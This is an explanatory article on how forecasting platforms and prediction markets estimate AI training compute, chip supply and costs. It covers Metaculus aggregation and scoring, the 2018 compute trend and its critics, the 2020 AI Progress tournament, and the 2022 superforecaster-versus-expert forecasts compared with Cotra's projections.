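# Forecasting platforms and prediction markets for AI compute and chip supply

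## What is forecast, how forecasts are pooled, and how they are scored

Forecasting AI compute and chip supply means estimating how much computation AI will use, what it will cost, how many specialised chips manufacturers will produce and who will be able to buy them. Analysts at research organisations do some of this work. Much of the rest happens on forecasting platforms, which are websites that collect and combine probability forecasts from many people, and on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. The platforms took up the subject around 2018, and real-money exchanges added contracts on the hourly rental price of AI chips in 2026.

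People forecast computation because it is linked to AI performance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, reports in its overview *AI scaling* that more computation, power and data have consistently led to better systems. Regulators rely on the same link. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers whose training runs exceed 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Forecasts of computation therefore help people predict what AI systems will be able to do and how many of them a given law will cover.

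### The quantities and their units

Most questions concern one of five quantities: the training compute of the largest models, the cost of a training run, the price of computation, the output and sales of AI chips, and the hourly rent for one chip.

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in one training run, the computation that produces one trained model. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, in the definition of Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025). The abbreviation causes trouble, because hardware makers write FLOP/s or FLOPS for a speed, and a speed is not an amount. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), an early survey of how fast training runs were growing, used the petaFLOP/s-day and compared it to the kilowatt-hour. A machine that performs 10¹⁵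 operations per second and runs for one day has done one petaFLOP/s-day of work. With 86,400 seconds in a day,

1 petaFLOP/s-day = 10¹⁵ × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Metaculus, one of the largest forecasting platforms, has a question titled *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021), which uses petaFLOP/s-days as its unit. A companion question uses FLOP, with a displayed forecast of 5 × 10²⁶, or about 5.8 million petaFLOP/s-days.

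Where a developer does not state the total, anyone who knows the size of the model and of its training data can estimate it. A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and its training text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to the organisation's database of models, gives the reasoning. Running one token forward through the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, in which the training procedure works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as much again. That makes 6 FLOP for each parameter and token:

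training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Apertus, an openly documented Swiss language model, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A more detailed estimate by Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, is 7 per cent higher, at 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 78,000 petaFLOP/s-days. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so *UberWeb* (2026) counts only the active ones. For Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and 17 trillion training tokens, this gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion would give a figure about 30 times too high.

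Someone who doesn't know a model's size can instead estimate its training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chip's peak speed and the fraction of that peak reached in practice. Epoch AI puts this fraction at 30 to 50 per cent for large runs. For AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, OpenAI got 0.0054 petaFLOP/s-days by counting operations and 0.0058 from hardware time. For a later experiment in automatic network design, the two results were 22 and 31. The error can be much larger when developers publish neither set of details. Epoch AI based its figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, on second-hand reports about hardware and duration, and labels it speculative.

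The simplest estimate of a training run's cost is chip time multiplied by the rental price. Chip time is usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processing unit (GPU) running for one hour. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, multiplies about 250,000 GPU-hours by an assumed price of 2 euros each to get 500,000 euros. Using the hardware's purchase price gives a very different figure. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) measures investment in a run as the up-front cost of the whole computing cluster, including servers, switches and cables. A cluster lasts longer than any one run, so the share of its cost assigned to a single run (the amortised cost) is far smaller.

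The cost of a training run also depends on where the run is taken to begin and end. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on the successor to the Swiss model, reports roughly 2 million GPU-hours of production training, while the whole project had an allocation of 9 million. At a fixed rental price per GPU-hour, counting the full allocation makes the cost four and a half times as high. The wording of a question about the most expensive training run has to settle both points, or participants will be forecasting different things.

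The price of computation can be expressed as money per operation or as operations per unit of money. The EngGPT2 run took 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, which at half a million euros comes to about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per euro. Hardware analysts more often use price-performance, which is a chip's speed divided by its purchase price.

Chip output can mean units or computing power, and the two grow at different rates because chips improve. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them, about 65 per cent more than in the previous quarter. Epoch AI estimates that their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, a measure that uses Nvidia's H100 as the standard chip. A forecaster who predicted the number of units correctly could still have missed a good part of the growth in computing power. Forecasters also have to decide which chips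 count. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* includes only chips above a minimum performance and a minimum performance per area of silicon, both set just below the levels of Nvidia's best chip of 2021.

Providers charge different rates to rent out the same GPU, so there is no single price to forecast. Exchanges therefore need a rental index, a published daily average of the hourly price for a given GPU.

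All five quantities depend on one supply chain. Companies such as Nvidia design the chips but own no chip factories. A foundry, usually TSMC of Taiwan, etches the designs into silicon wafers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Packaging plants then mount the processor and memory side by side on a common base, and few plants can do this in volume. Data centres provide the servers, networking, cooling and electricity. Every stage is necessary, so the scarcest one limits the total, and anyone who watches only chip orders may overlook a shortage of memory or packaging. The uncertainty adds up across the stages, and Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* gives a twentyfold range, from 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents.

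### How many opinions become one number

Metaculus participants submit forecasts instead of trading. They enter a probability for a yes-or-no question and draw a probability curve over the possible values for a question about a number, such as the size of the largest training run in a given year. To compute the community prediction, Metaculus takes each person's latest forecast and numbers these from the oldest (n = 1) to the newest. Each forecast gets a weight proportional to e raised to the power √n. The community prediction on a yes-or-no question is the weighted median, the point at which the forecasts below and above carry equal weight.

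Suppose five people enter forecasts of 20, 30, 40, 60 and 70 per cent, from oldest to newest. The plain median is 40 per cent. The platform gives the newest forecast 32 per cent of the weight and the oldest 9 per cent, so the weighted median is 60 per cent. In a crowd of a hundred, the ten newest forecasts have more than two-fifths of the weight, so roughly ten people have to change their forecasts before the published figure moves much. For numerical questions, the platform uses the same weights to combine the individual curves into one.

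Metaculus hides the community prediction when a question opens so that the first few forecasts don't anchor the rest. By default, it also excludes bots from the community prediction. A forecast expires after a tenth of the question's lifetime, or about five months for a question open for four years, unless the forecaster renews it or has changed the expiry setting.

Recency may not be the best basis for weighting forecasts. The paper *Kairosis* describes a pooling method that estimates when the spread of forecasts last shifted and gives most weight to those made since then. This method beat standard ones in the paper's tests. Metaculus used to publish a second aggregate that weighted forecasters by their past accuracy. On questions that resolved in 2021, its average error score was 0.107, against 0.108 for the simpler community prediction. Metaculus retired it in November 2024.

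Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and most participants are volunteers who compete for points, medals and rankings, with cash prizes in tournaments. For some clients, Metaculus also hires "Pro Forecasters", who need at least 75 resolved questions and a year of experience. *Metaculus and medians* includes a common complaint that participants cannot choose how much to bet, so an expert who is nearly certain counts no more than a stranger who is guessing. It also includes the reply that giving each person one vote and taking the median keeps out most of the extreme forecasts. I find this reply stronger for simple yes-or-no questions than for technical ones, where the few people who know the packaging industry may all be on one side of the median.

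Manifold users trade with mana, a play currency that they cannot exchange for cash, and each new user receives 1,000 mana. Each share in the correct answer pays 1 mana when the question resolves and each share in a wrong answer pays nothing, so a price of 0.50 corresponds to a probability of 50 per cent. A trader who believes the true chance is 60 per cent can buy at 0.50 and expect to gain 0.10 per share. Buying pushes the price up, and the trader can expect no gain from buying more once it reaches 0.60. Trades go first to other users' limit orders, which are standing offers at a fixed price, and then to an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and raises it as people buy. The question's creator pays a fee that funds this program, and a larger fund makes the price harder to move.

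Traders on Manifold can therefore back a strong opinion with a large stake, which participants on Metaculus cannot do. Their reward is standing among other users. Astral Codex Ten's *Play Money And Reputation Systems* calls play money "a reputation system in disguise", since a large balance is mostly a sign of good forecasts. Manifold works less well for long questions, because a stake on chip supply in 2030 is tied up until then. It reduces this problem by lending users mana against their open positions.

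Kalshi and Polymarket do the same with real money. Kalshi is an exchange regulated under United States derivatives law, while Polymarket runs on a blockchain and takes stakes in a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. Both list event contracts, which pay one dollar if the event happens and nothing otherwise. If one trader offers 40 cents for "yes" and another offers 60 cents for "no", the exchange matches them, holds the dollar and pays it to the winner. The last "yes" price, 40 cents, is then read as a 40 per cent probability. Each contract gives only one probability, so to forecast a price across its whole range, an exchange has to list several contracts with rising thresholds.

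Trading with real money encourages informed people to take part and discourages careless ones, but it also attracts people with motives other than accuracy. A firm that owns GPUs may pay more than its own forecast justifies for a contract that pays out when rents fall, because the contract insures it against lost income. Prices of long contracts can also understate probabilities unless the exchange pays interest on the stake. At 4 per cent interest, a certain dollar four years from now is worth 85 cents today, so a four-year contract priced at 85 cents may reflect near certainty.

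The organiser of an expert panel picks the members, asks each for a central estimate and a range, and averages the answers. In March 2025 Epoch AI asked 13 of its own staff for a median and a 10th and 90th percentile for investment in the largest training run of 2028. It then compared their average with the scenarios in its report. Panel members usually have their professional reputation at stake, and sometimes receive a fee. They know the subject, but they are few and often share sources and colleagues. Epoch AI was also checking its projections against estimates from its own employees. Other panels recruit superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record in earlier tournaments.

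The averaging method matters a lot for quantities like these. If three experts say 10²⁶, 10²⁷ and 10²⁸ FLOP, the ordinary mean is 3.7 × 10²⁷, which mostly reflects the highest answer. The median and the geometric mean (which averages the exponents) are both 10²⁷.

A forecast can be scored only after someone decides what happened, a step called resolution. On Manifold, the question's creator resolves it, though moderators can overrule the creator. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve questions. They declare a question ambiguous if the facts remain unclear, and annul it if the facts are clear but the question's rules no longer fit them. If a question's source substantially changes its method, they generally use the old method or a similar source, and annul the question if neither is available. This rule matters for training compute, where the source's figure is often a disputed estimate.

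### Scores, calibration and yardsticks

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 90 per cent scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.9² = 0.81 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

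The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so higher is better and zero is perfect. It differs most from the Brier score for probabilities near 0 or 1. A reader of *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?* objected that the Brier score hardly separates a wrong forecast of 97 per cent from a wrong forecast of 99.999 per cent. The Brier scores are 0.94 and 1.00, whereas the logarithmic scores are −3.5 and −11.5.

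Both rules are proper, meaning that people do best on average by stating what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* works this out for a forecaster who thinks an event 80 per cent likely, using its Baseline score, a rescaled logarithmic score on which 50 per cent earns 0 and perfection earns 100. The same calculation for the Brier score picks out the same answer:

| Stated probability | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected Baseline score (higher is better) |
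|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.170 | +24 |
| 80% | 0.160 | +28 |
| 90% | 0.170 | +21 |
| 99% | 0.196 | −34 |

Metaculus averages these scores over the life of a question, which rewards forecasters for being right early. Its Peer score compares each forecaster with the others on the same question, and tournament prizes are proportional to the square of a forecaster's summed Peer scores.

For a question about a number, the logarithmic score uses the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the true value. A narrower curve tends to improve the score only when the forecaster has good reason to be confident. Suppose a question's scale runs from 10²⁴ to 10³⁰ FLOP, six factors of ten, and a flat curve over the whole scale has height 1. A forecaster who spreads the probability evenly over two of the six factors has a curve of height 3 there, and scores ln 3 = 1.1 if the answer falls inside that range.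 If it falls elsewhere on the scale, Metaculus applies a minimum height of 0.01 and the score is −4.6.

Calibration is a property of many forecasts together. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70 per cent of the events they gave a 70 per cent chance happen, and if about half of all numerical answers fall between their stated 25th and 75th percentiles. Calibration is only part of accuracy, since a forecaster who always states the long-run average frequency is well calibrated but uninformative. It is also hard to judge from questions on compute, because there are few of them and one surge in spending can push most of the answers in the same direction. Twenty questions may therefore provide little more evidence than two or three.

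Errors in forecasts of training compute are best measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A forecast of 10²⁶ FLOP against an outcome of 5 × 10²⁶ is off by 0.7 orders of magnitude, the base-ten logarithm of 5. Percentage errors treat the two directions unequally, since a forecast ten times too low is off by 90 per cent and one ten times too high is off by 900 per cent. Orders of magnitude can also be converted into time. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.6 times a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes about 18 months.

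The outcomes are uncertain on the same scale. Epoch AI gives the entries in its database 90 per cent confidence ranges, which are a factor of 3 either way for entries labelled "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". A forecast that differs from a speculative entry by a factor of 3 may therefore be closer to the true value than the entry is.

A score means little without a baseline to compare it with. The simplest baseline is the no-change forecast, which repeats the last known value. Trend extrapolation instead multiplies that value by the past annual growth factor once for every year ahead. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. With 10²⁶ as a round starting point, the no-change forecast for February 2027 is still 10²⁶, while extrapolation at 4.6 times a year gives 2.1 × 10²⁷. For yes-or-no questions, the baseline has to be a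 simple probability. *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information* compares the platform's record with constant and linear predictions of this kind, and gives separate figures for questions on AI.

Extrapolation requires choosing a growth rate. In 2018 OpenAI measured that training compute grew roughly tenfold a year. Over five years, that rate and Epoch AI's later one give forecasts about fifty times apart, so a fair baseline uses only the data that forecasters had at the time. Training compute has risen so steeply that almost any informed person beats a no-change forecast, which makes extrapolation the more meaningful test. GPU rental prices, however, can rise or fall, and the last known price may be hard to beat.

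## The first questions about AI compute, 2018 to 2021

The first forecasting questions about AI compute grew out of a blog post, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which contained the survey of training runs from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI's researchers looked for results that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough published detail for an estimate. They plotted about fifteen, dating from 2012 to 2017, and aimed to get each one right to within a factor of 2 or 3. Over that period the largest run grew more than 300,000-fold, and the line of best fit doubled every 3.4 months. (The post originally gave 3.5 months, the figure that AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes.)

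OpenAI attributed most of this growth to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. It expected cost to end the trend eventually, since the largest runs already used hardware worth several million dollars. But OpenAI thought it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term". Greg Brockman, then its chief technology officer, predicted at a congressional hearing that the trend would continue for another five years on existing types of hardware.

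### What the 2018 rate implied

A quantity that doubles every 3.4 months grows each year by a factor of

2^(12/3.4) ≈ 11.5.

That is about 130-fold in two years and 200,000-fold in five. Lohn and Musser (2022) extrapolated the fitted line in *AI and Compute*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which had started the forecasting platform Foretell in 2020. The line reached 20,000 petaFLOP/s-days when OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, and just over a million at the end of 2021. The table extends the line at the same rate and compares it with the largest known training runs.

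| Date | 2018 trendline (petaFLOP/s-days) | Largest known run (petaFLOP/s-days) | Trendline too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 20,000 | 3,640 (GPT-3) | 5.5 |
| January 2022 | about 1 million | 13,542 | about 75 |
| February 2023 | about 16 million | 31,713 | about 500 |
| July 2025 | about 5.6 billion | 5.8 million (Grok 4) | about 1,000 |

The line also implied that, at Google's cloud prices of the time, the largest training run would cost over $450 million at the end of 2021 and more than US GDP by June 2026. If the compute that a dollar buys had doubled every two years, the cost would still have passed US GDP by May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend had to break within two or three years, if it had not done so already.

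Later estimates of the growth rate were lower. A larger collection of models from 2012 to early 2022 gave a doubling time of 5.7 months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* now lists a doubling time of 5.2 months for leading language models since 2020, or growth of 5 times a year. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's data is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The 2018 trend line passes that level in September 2022, almost three years before Grok 4 came out.

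### Early objections

Some readers doubted the trend within weeks. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) asked how long anyone could afford it. Carey assumed that compute grew tenfold about every year and that its price fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from $10 million, a rough estimate for AlphaGo Zero, a private company would reach a $20 billion experiment in 3.5 to 4.5 years, and the US government would reach $200 billion, or 1 per cent of GDP, in 5 to 6. (These times are slightly too long because Carey's footnotes confuse years per tenfold increase with tenfold increases per year; the government's range should be 4.5 to 5.5 years.) Hardware a thousand times cheaper than expected would delay these limits by only 3 or 4 years. The same arithmetic implies a first billion-dollar experiment around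 the end of 2020, whereas the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast in 2020 that a training run would cost a billion dollars in 2025.

These were upper limits, and Carey noted that growth could stop sooner. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Garfinkel argued more generally that if compute had grown faster than people had realised, each unit of it had produced less progress than they had thought, and the growth was less sustainable. Garfinkel therefore saw the same data as a reason to expect AI progress to slow down.

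*“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021) reported that the compute used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten times between 2015 and 2018. Had the earlier trend continued, the largest run in 2021 would have needed roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3 and cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. But Lohn and Musser describe the 3.4-month doubling as continuing "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3.

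AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 petaFLOP/s-days in October 2017, about fifty times the level that Lohn and Musser's trend line implies for that month. GPT-3, 31 months later, used not quite twice as much as AlphaGo Zero, which looks as if growth had nearly stopped. But GPT-3 was below the trend line by a factor of 5.5, which is only about eight months of growth. The comparison with AlphaGo Zero seems more useful to a forecaster, because the questions of the time were about when someone would break the record, which AlphaGo Zero held. An unusually large run at the end of a short series also steepens the fitted line, so some of the apparent slowdown may come from the 2018 estimate of growth having been too high.

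Forecasters at the time could not be sure what the record was. In January 2019, DeepMind described in a blog post how it had trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. One reading of that post gave 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have put AlphaStar roughly on trend. The 2021 critique gave 2 × 10²³, based on a later paper in *Nature*, and a commenter corrected this to 6 × 10²². The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 40, mainly because people disagreed about how many copies of the program DeepMind had trained at once and for how long.

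### The trend as a forecasting question

In January 2019 Metaculus opened a question on whether anyone would train an AI with an Avogadro's number of operations, about 6 × 10²³, before the end of the year. That is 7,000 petaFLOP/s-days, a little under four times the compute used to train AlphaGo Zero. At the 2018 rate, extrapolating from AlphaGo Zero would have put such a run by the spring of 2018, and extrapolating from the fitted line would have put it at about the end of 2019. The 68 participants in Metaculus' *Will an AI be trained using an Avogadro's number of operations* (2019) gave a 70 per cent chance to such a run before the end of the year. None took place, so the forecast's Brier score was 0.49. In 2020 GPT-3 used only about half the required compute.

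On a separate part of its site for AI, Metaculus also asked whether the trend would break, meaning that by 2024 a two-year interval would have passed in which the AI-compute trend did not double. Two companion questions used 8-fold and 32-fold growth instead of doubling. All three thresholds were far below the 2018 rate, which gives 130-fold growth in two years. The rules counted the operations used to train one system, at any numerical precision, and excluded any search for a good design beforehand. They dated a training run by its first public announcement.

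A handful of forecasters worked through the three questions together in 2019. Most put the chance of an interval without a doubling at 10 to 30 per cent, one without an eightfold increase at 40 to 60 per cent, and one without a 32-fold increase at 60 to 90 per cent. They had little history to go on, counting only five two-year periods between 2012 and 2018. The record had at least doubled in four of these and grown tenfold in three. One forecaster instead assumed that price-performance and spending would each double every year, which implies fourfold annual growth. That was close to the rate Epoch AI later measured, and much closer than the 2018 trend.

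On the estimates now available, forecasters were too confident that the record for training compute would keep growing, though they expected far less growth than the trendline implied. If AlphaStar's training run was small, the record barely rose between AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 and GPT-3 in May 2020. If the run was as large as the highest estimate, about 28,000 petaFLOP/s-days, nobody beat it for at least three years, because the largest run that Metaculus recognised by January 2022 was half that size.

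Some questions failed because they had no clear answer. Metaculus' *Amplified forecasting* (2020) asked participants to predict one person's "informed prediction" of the largest training run before 2030. It was open for eight days, drew 23 forecasters and resolved as ambiguous.

### The Forecasting AI Progress tournament

In December 2020 Metaculus began a tournament with cash prizes and many more questions. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned the questions, which covered hardware and supercomputing, AI benchmarks, research trends and economic effects. It also paid Hypermind, another forecasting company, $121,124 to collaborate on the project, and Hypermind ran the same questions in parallel.

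Metaculus offered $50,000 in prizes for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020). The contest had three rounds of about 30 questions each on the state of AI 6, 12 and 24 months after the round opened. The top five forecasters shared $7,000 in the first round, $9,000 in the second and $7,500 in the third. Another $20,000 went to the top five across all rounds and $6,500 to the best essays. Participants had two months to forecast in each round and had to answer every question in it to qualify for a prize.

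Each round also included questions that would resolve only after the prizes had been awarded. Metaculus required participants to answer them and suggested that they might matter most for understanding the future of AI, but the answers did not count towards the prizes. Participants therefore had a financial reason to answer these questions but not to think hard about them.

The tournament included the Metaculus question, opened on 14 January 2021, on the maximum compute ever used in training an AI experiment by each of several dates. For January 2022, the median community prediction was 16,980, with half of the probability between 7,700 and 37,300. The result was 13,542.

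Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto used Metaculus's accuracy-weighted aggregate forecast, since retired, at each question's close. Ten of the questions concerned compute and hardware. Several of these rely on the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers, which gives speeds in exaFLOPS (10¹⁸ operations per second).

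| Question | Median forecast | Result | Forecast ÷ result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run by January 2022 (petaFLOP/s-days) | 16,229 | 13,542 | 1.20 |
| Largest training run by February 2023 (petaFLOP/s-days) | 57,278 | 31,713 | 1.81 |
| Combined speed of the TOP500, June 2021 (exaFLOPS) | 3.17 | 2.80 | 1.13 |
| Combined speed of the TOP500, November 2021 (exaFLOPS) | 3.95 | 3.04 | 1.30 |
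| Combined speed of the TOP500, November 2022 (exaFLOPS) | 5.42 | 4.86 | 1.11 |
| Fastest supercomputer, November 2022 (exaFLOPS) | 1.28 | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| US share of TOP500 speed, June 2021 (%) | 30.3 | 30.6 | 0.99 |
| US share of TOP500 speed, November 2022 (%) | 38.6 | 43.7 | 0.88 |
| GPU price-performance, June 2021 (benchmark points per dollar) | 62.9 | 40.8 | 1.54 |
| GPU price-performance, January 2022 (benchmark points per dollar) | 68.8 | 23.2 | 2.97 |

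Forecasters were too high on eight of the ten, but they did well on training compute. Their forecasts for January 2022, made about a year ahead, were off by a factor of 1.2, and those for February 2023, made about 22 months ahead, were off by a factor of 1.8. Both errors are within the uncertainty of the estimates themselves. GPT-3's figure would have been 3.7 times too low for January 2022 and 8.7 times too low for February 2023, while the 2018 trendline was too high by factors of about 75 and 500. The crowd had evidently stopped believing in the 3.4-month doubling by early 2021.

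The worst misses were on GPU prices. The Metaculus question *What will be the average top price performance (in G3D Mark /$)* used a measure that divides a card's score on a graphics benchmark by its price. For June 2021, the community put half of its probability between 60.8 and 67.6, but the answer was 40.8. Prices had shot up after the pandemic, when supply disruptions coincided with demand from cryptocurrency miners, and Lohn and Musser report GPUs selling at two or three times their retail price. The chips were no slower, but a doubled price halves price-performance, so the shortage alone can account for misses of this size. By the third date Metaculus asked about, the figure had recovered to 80.1.

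The community's Baseline score for June 2021 was −159, far worse than a uniform forecast over the whole range would have earned. Its Peer score was slightly positive, at 10, so the typical participant did even worse. Forecasters had assumed that a smooth trend in chip design would continue, and they gave almost no probability to a supply shock. Trend extrapolation also fails to account for such shocks, and a no-change forecast would have been wrong in the same direction.

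Prieto found no overall bias across the tournament. Forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks and overestimated growth in compute and in the number of research papers. The ten compute questions overlap, since one price spike accounts for both of the largest misses and three questions track the same TOP500 total. Prieto also doubts that the TOP500 has much to do with AI, since most of its machines run scientific simulations and some of the fastest have no GPUs.

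The tournament's average logarithmic score was 0.70, on a scale where a flat guess scores zero. The average for all numerical questions on Metaculus was 2.17. An earlier set of AI questions, answered in late 2019 and early 2020 by a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts, averaged 1.77 on its 11 numerical questions. The two groups answered different questions, and Prieto thinks the tournament's may have been harder, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that a selected group beats an open contest with prizes.

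The training-compute question still has one date to resolve, the end of 2030. When forecasting closed in March 2025, the Metaculus median for that date was 71.9 million petaFLOP/s-days, with quartiles of 7 million and 1.1 billion. This time the median may well be too low. It is only about twelve times the compute used to train Grok 4, an increase that would take about nineteen months if the record grew fivefold each year. Four years of growth at that rate from Grok 4's level would take the record past the upper quartile.

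## The 2022 tournament: superforecasters and experts on compute costs

The Metaculus tournament was open to anyone, and its prizes depended on forecasts no more than two years ahead. In June 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies ways to improve forecasts, began the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) for 169 recruited participants, with some questions running to 2050 and 2100. The XPT was mainly about threats to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, but participants also forecast how much developers would spend on compute in the largest AI experiment (question 46) and how cheap computation would become (question 47). They could revise their answers until 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

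### How the tournament worked

About half the participants were superforecasters and half were experts on existential risk or on a particular threat. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a comparison Hadshar co-wrote with the institute, lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the institute's later accounts give 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

The tournament had four stages. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone and then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the members debated again before revising their individual forecasts. Most participants spent dozens of hours on this.

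A contest that rewards only accuracy gives participants a reason to withhold their best arguments, so the XPT also rewarded written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead both groups to the same good predictions. This failed on the main subject, existential risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. The experts' forecasts of AI spending did change, at least for 2030. They started much higher than the superforecasters' forecasts and fell a long way after discussion, while the superforecasters' rose only a little.

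For each quantity, participants gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. The group's forecast is the median of the 50th percentiles. The ranges below run from the median 5th percentile to the median 95th, so they show how uncertain a typical participant was. They can be narrow even when participants disagree widely.

Hadshar counts only 31 or 32 superforecasters and 14 to 21 experts on each compute question. Only five or six of those experts specialized in AI, and others knew about pandemics or nuclear weapons, so the results are weak evidence of what AI specialists believed in 2022.

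### The forecasts and Cotra's alternative

Superforecasters expected the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 to use $35 million of compute, with a range of $10 million to $70 million. The experts' median was $60 million. For 2030, the tournament's report classed forecasts below $110 million as low, which suggests that the middle of the distribution was somewhere near that figure. Superforecasters expected spending to double only every 8.4 years between 2024 and 2050, which gives

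$35 million × 2^(26/8.4) ≈ $300 million

for 2050. The same calculation with the ends of their range gives $50 million and $1 billion. For the experts, Hadshar gives only growth rates, of 5.7 to 19.5 per cent a year. Over 26 years the lower rate multiplies spending by about 4 and the higher by about 100.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had published very different forecasts in 2020. Cotra wanted to estimate when someone could afford the compute to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an economic effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated how much compute that would take from several biological quantities, such as the computing power of the human brain, and then projected how fast hardware would get cheaper, how much developers would increase their spending and how much more efficient training methods would become.

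| Quantity | Superforecasters, 2022 (range) | Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $35 million by end of 2024 ($10 million to $70 million) | $1 billion by 2025 |
| Doubling time of that cost afterwards | 8.4 years (6.7 to 11.2) | 2.5 years |
| FLOP per dollar | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 (3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸) | 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025 (2020 forecast); 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (2022 forecast) |
| Halving time of the price of compute | 4.1 years (2.6 to 7.5) | 2.5 years |

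Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion run required spending to double about every six months, which seemed consistent with the recent pace and with what companies such as Google could afford. Cotra expected a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. These figures were for completed runs, published or not, and Cotra guessed that the largest unpublished runs were already two to eight times the size of AlphaStar's.

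Cotra based the estimate of spending after 2025 on how much a company could raise. The largest technology companies had $50 billion to $100 billion or more in cash and were worth roughly ten times as much, and Cotra thought they might borrow 10 to 50 per cent of their market value for a project that could transform the economy. That made a project of several hundred billion dollars conceivable by 2040. A whole project might cost two to ten times as much as its final training run, so Cotra settled on $100 billion for that run. Growth from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040 means spending doubles about every 2.3 years. Over the long term, Cotra capped spending on one run at 1 per cent of the largest economy's GDP, citing the Manhattan and Apollo projects as precedents.

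In August 2022, after a fall in technology shares, Cotra wrote that a billion-dollar run by 2025 now seemed "a little less likely". The hardware forecast moved much further in the other direction. Cotra had used an Nvidia chip that was already being replaced, and its successor did two to three times as much computation per dollar. Big companies also paid only a third to a half of the rental price Cotra had used, and developers had learned to use about half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. Together, these corrections multiply the estimate by 6 to 14, which is consistent with its rise from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar.

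Superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra on one related question. They expected the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, to halve every 1.6 years, while Cotra assumed that progress in training methods generally would halve compute needs every 2 to 3.5 years. They may not really disagree, because Cotra deliberately assumed slower progress on a broad and poorly defined goal than on a narrow benchmark.

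### Why forecasters expected so little growth

The teams wrote summaries of their reasoning, which Hadshar quotes at length. Most of the lower spending forecasts came from applying "a modest multiplier" to the cost of a current project. Forecasters who predicted higher spending followed Cotra in starting from company budgets and national megaprojects, and asking how soon AI developers would spend that much.

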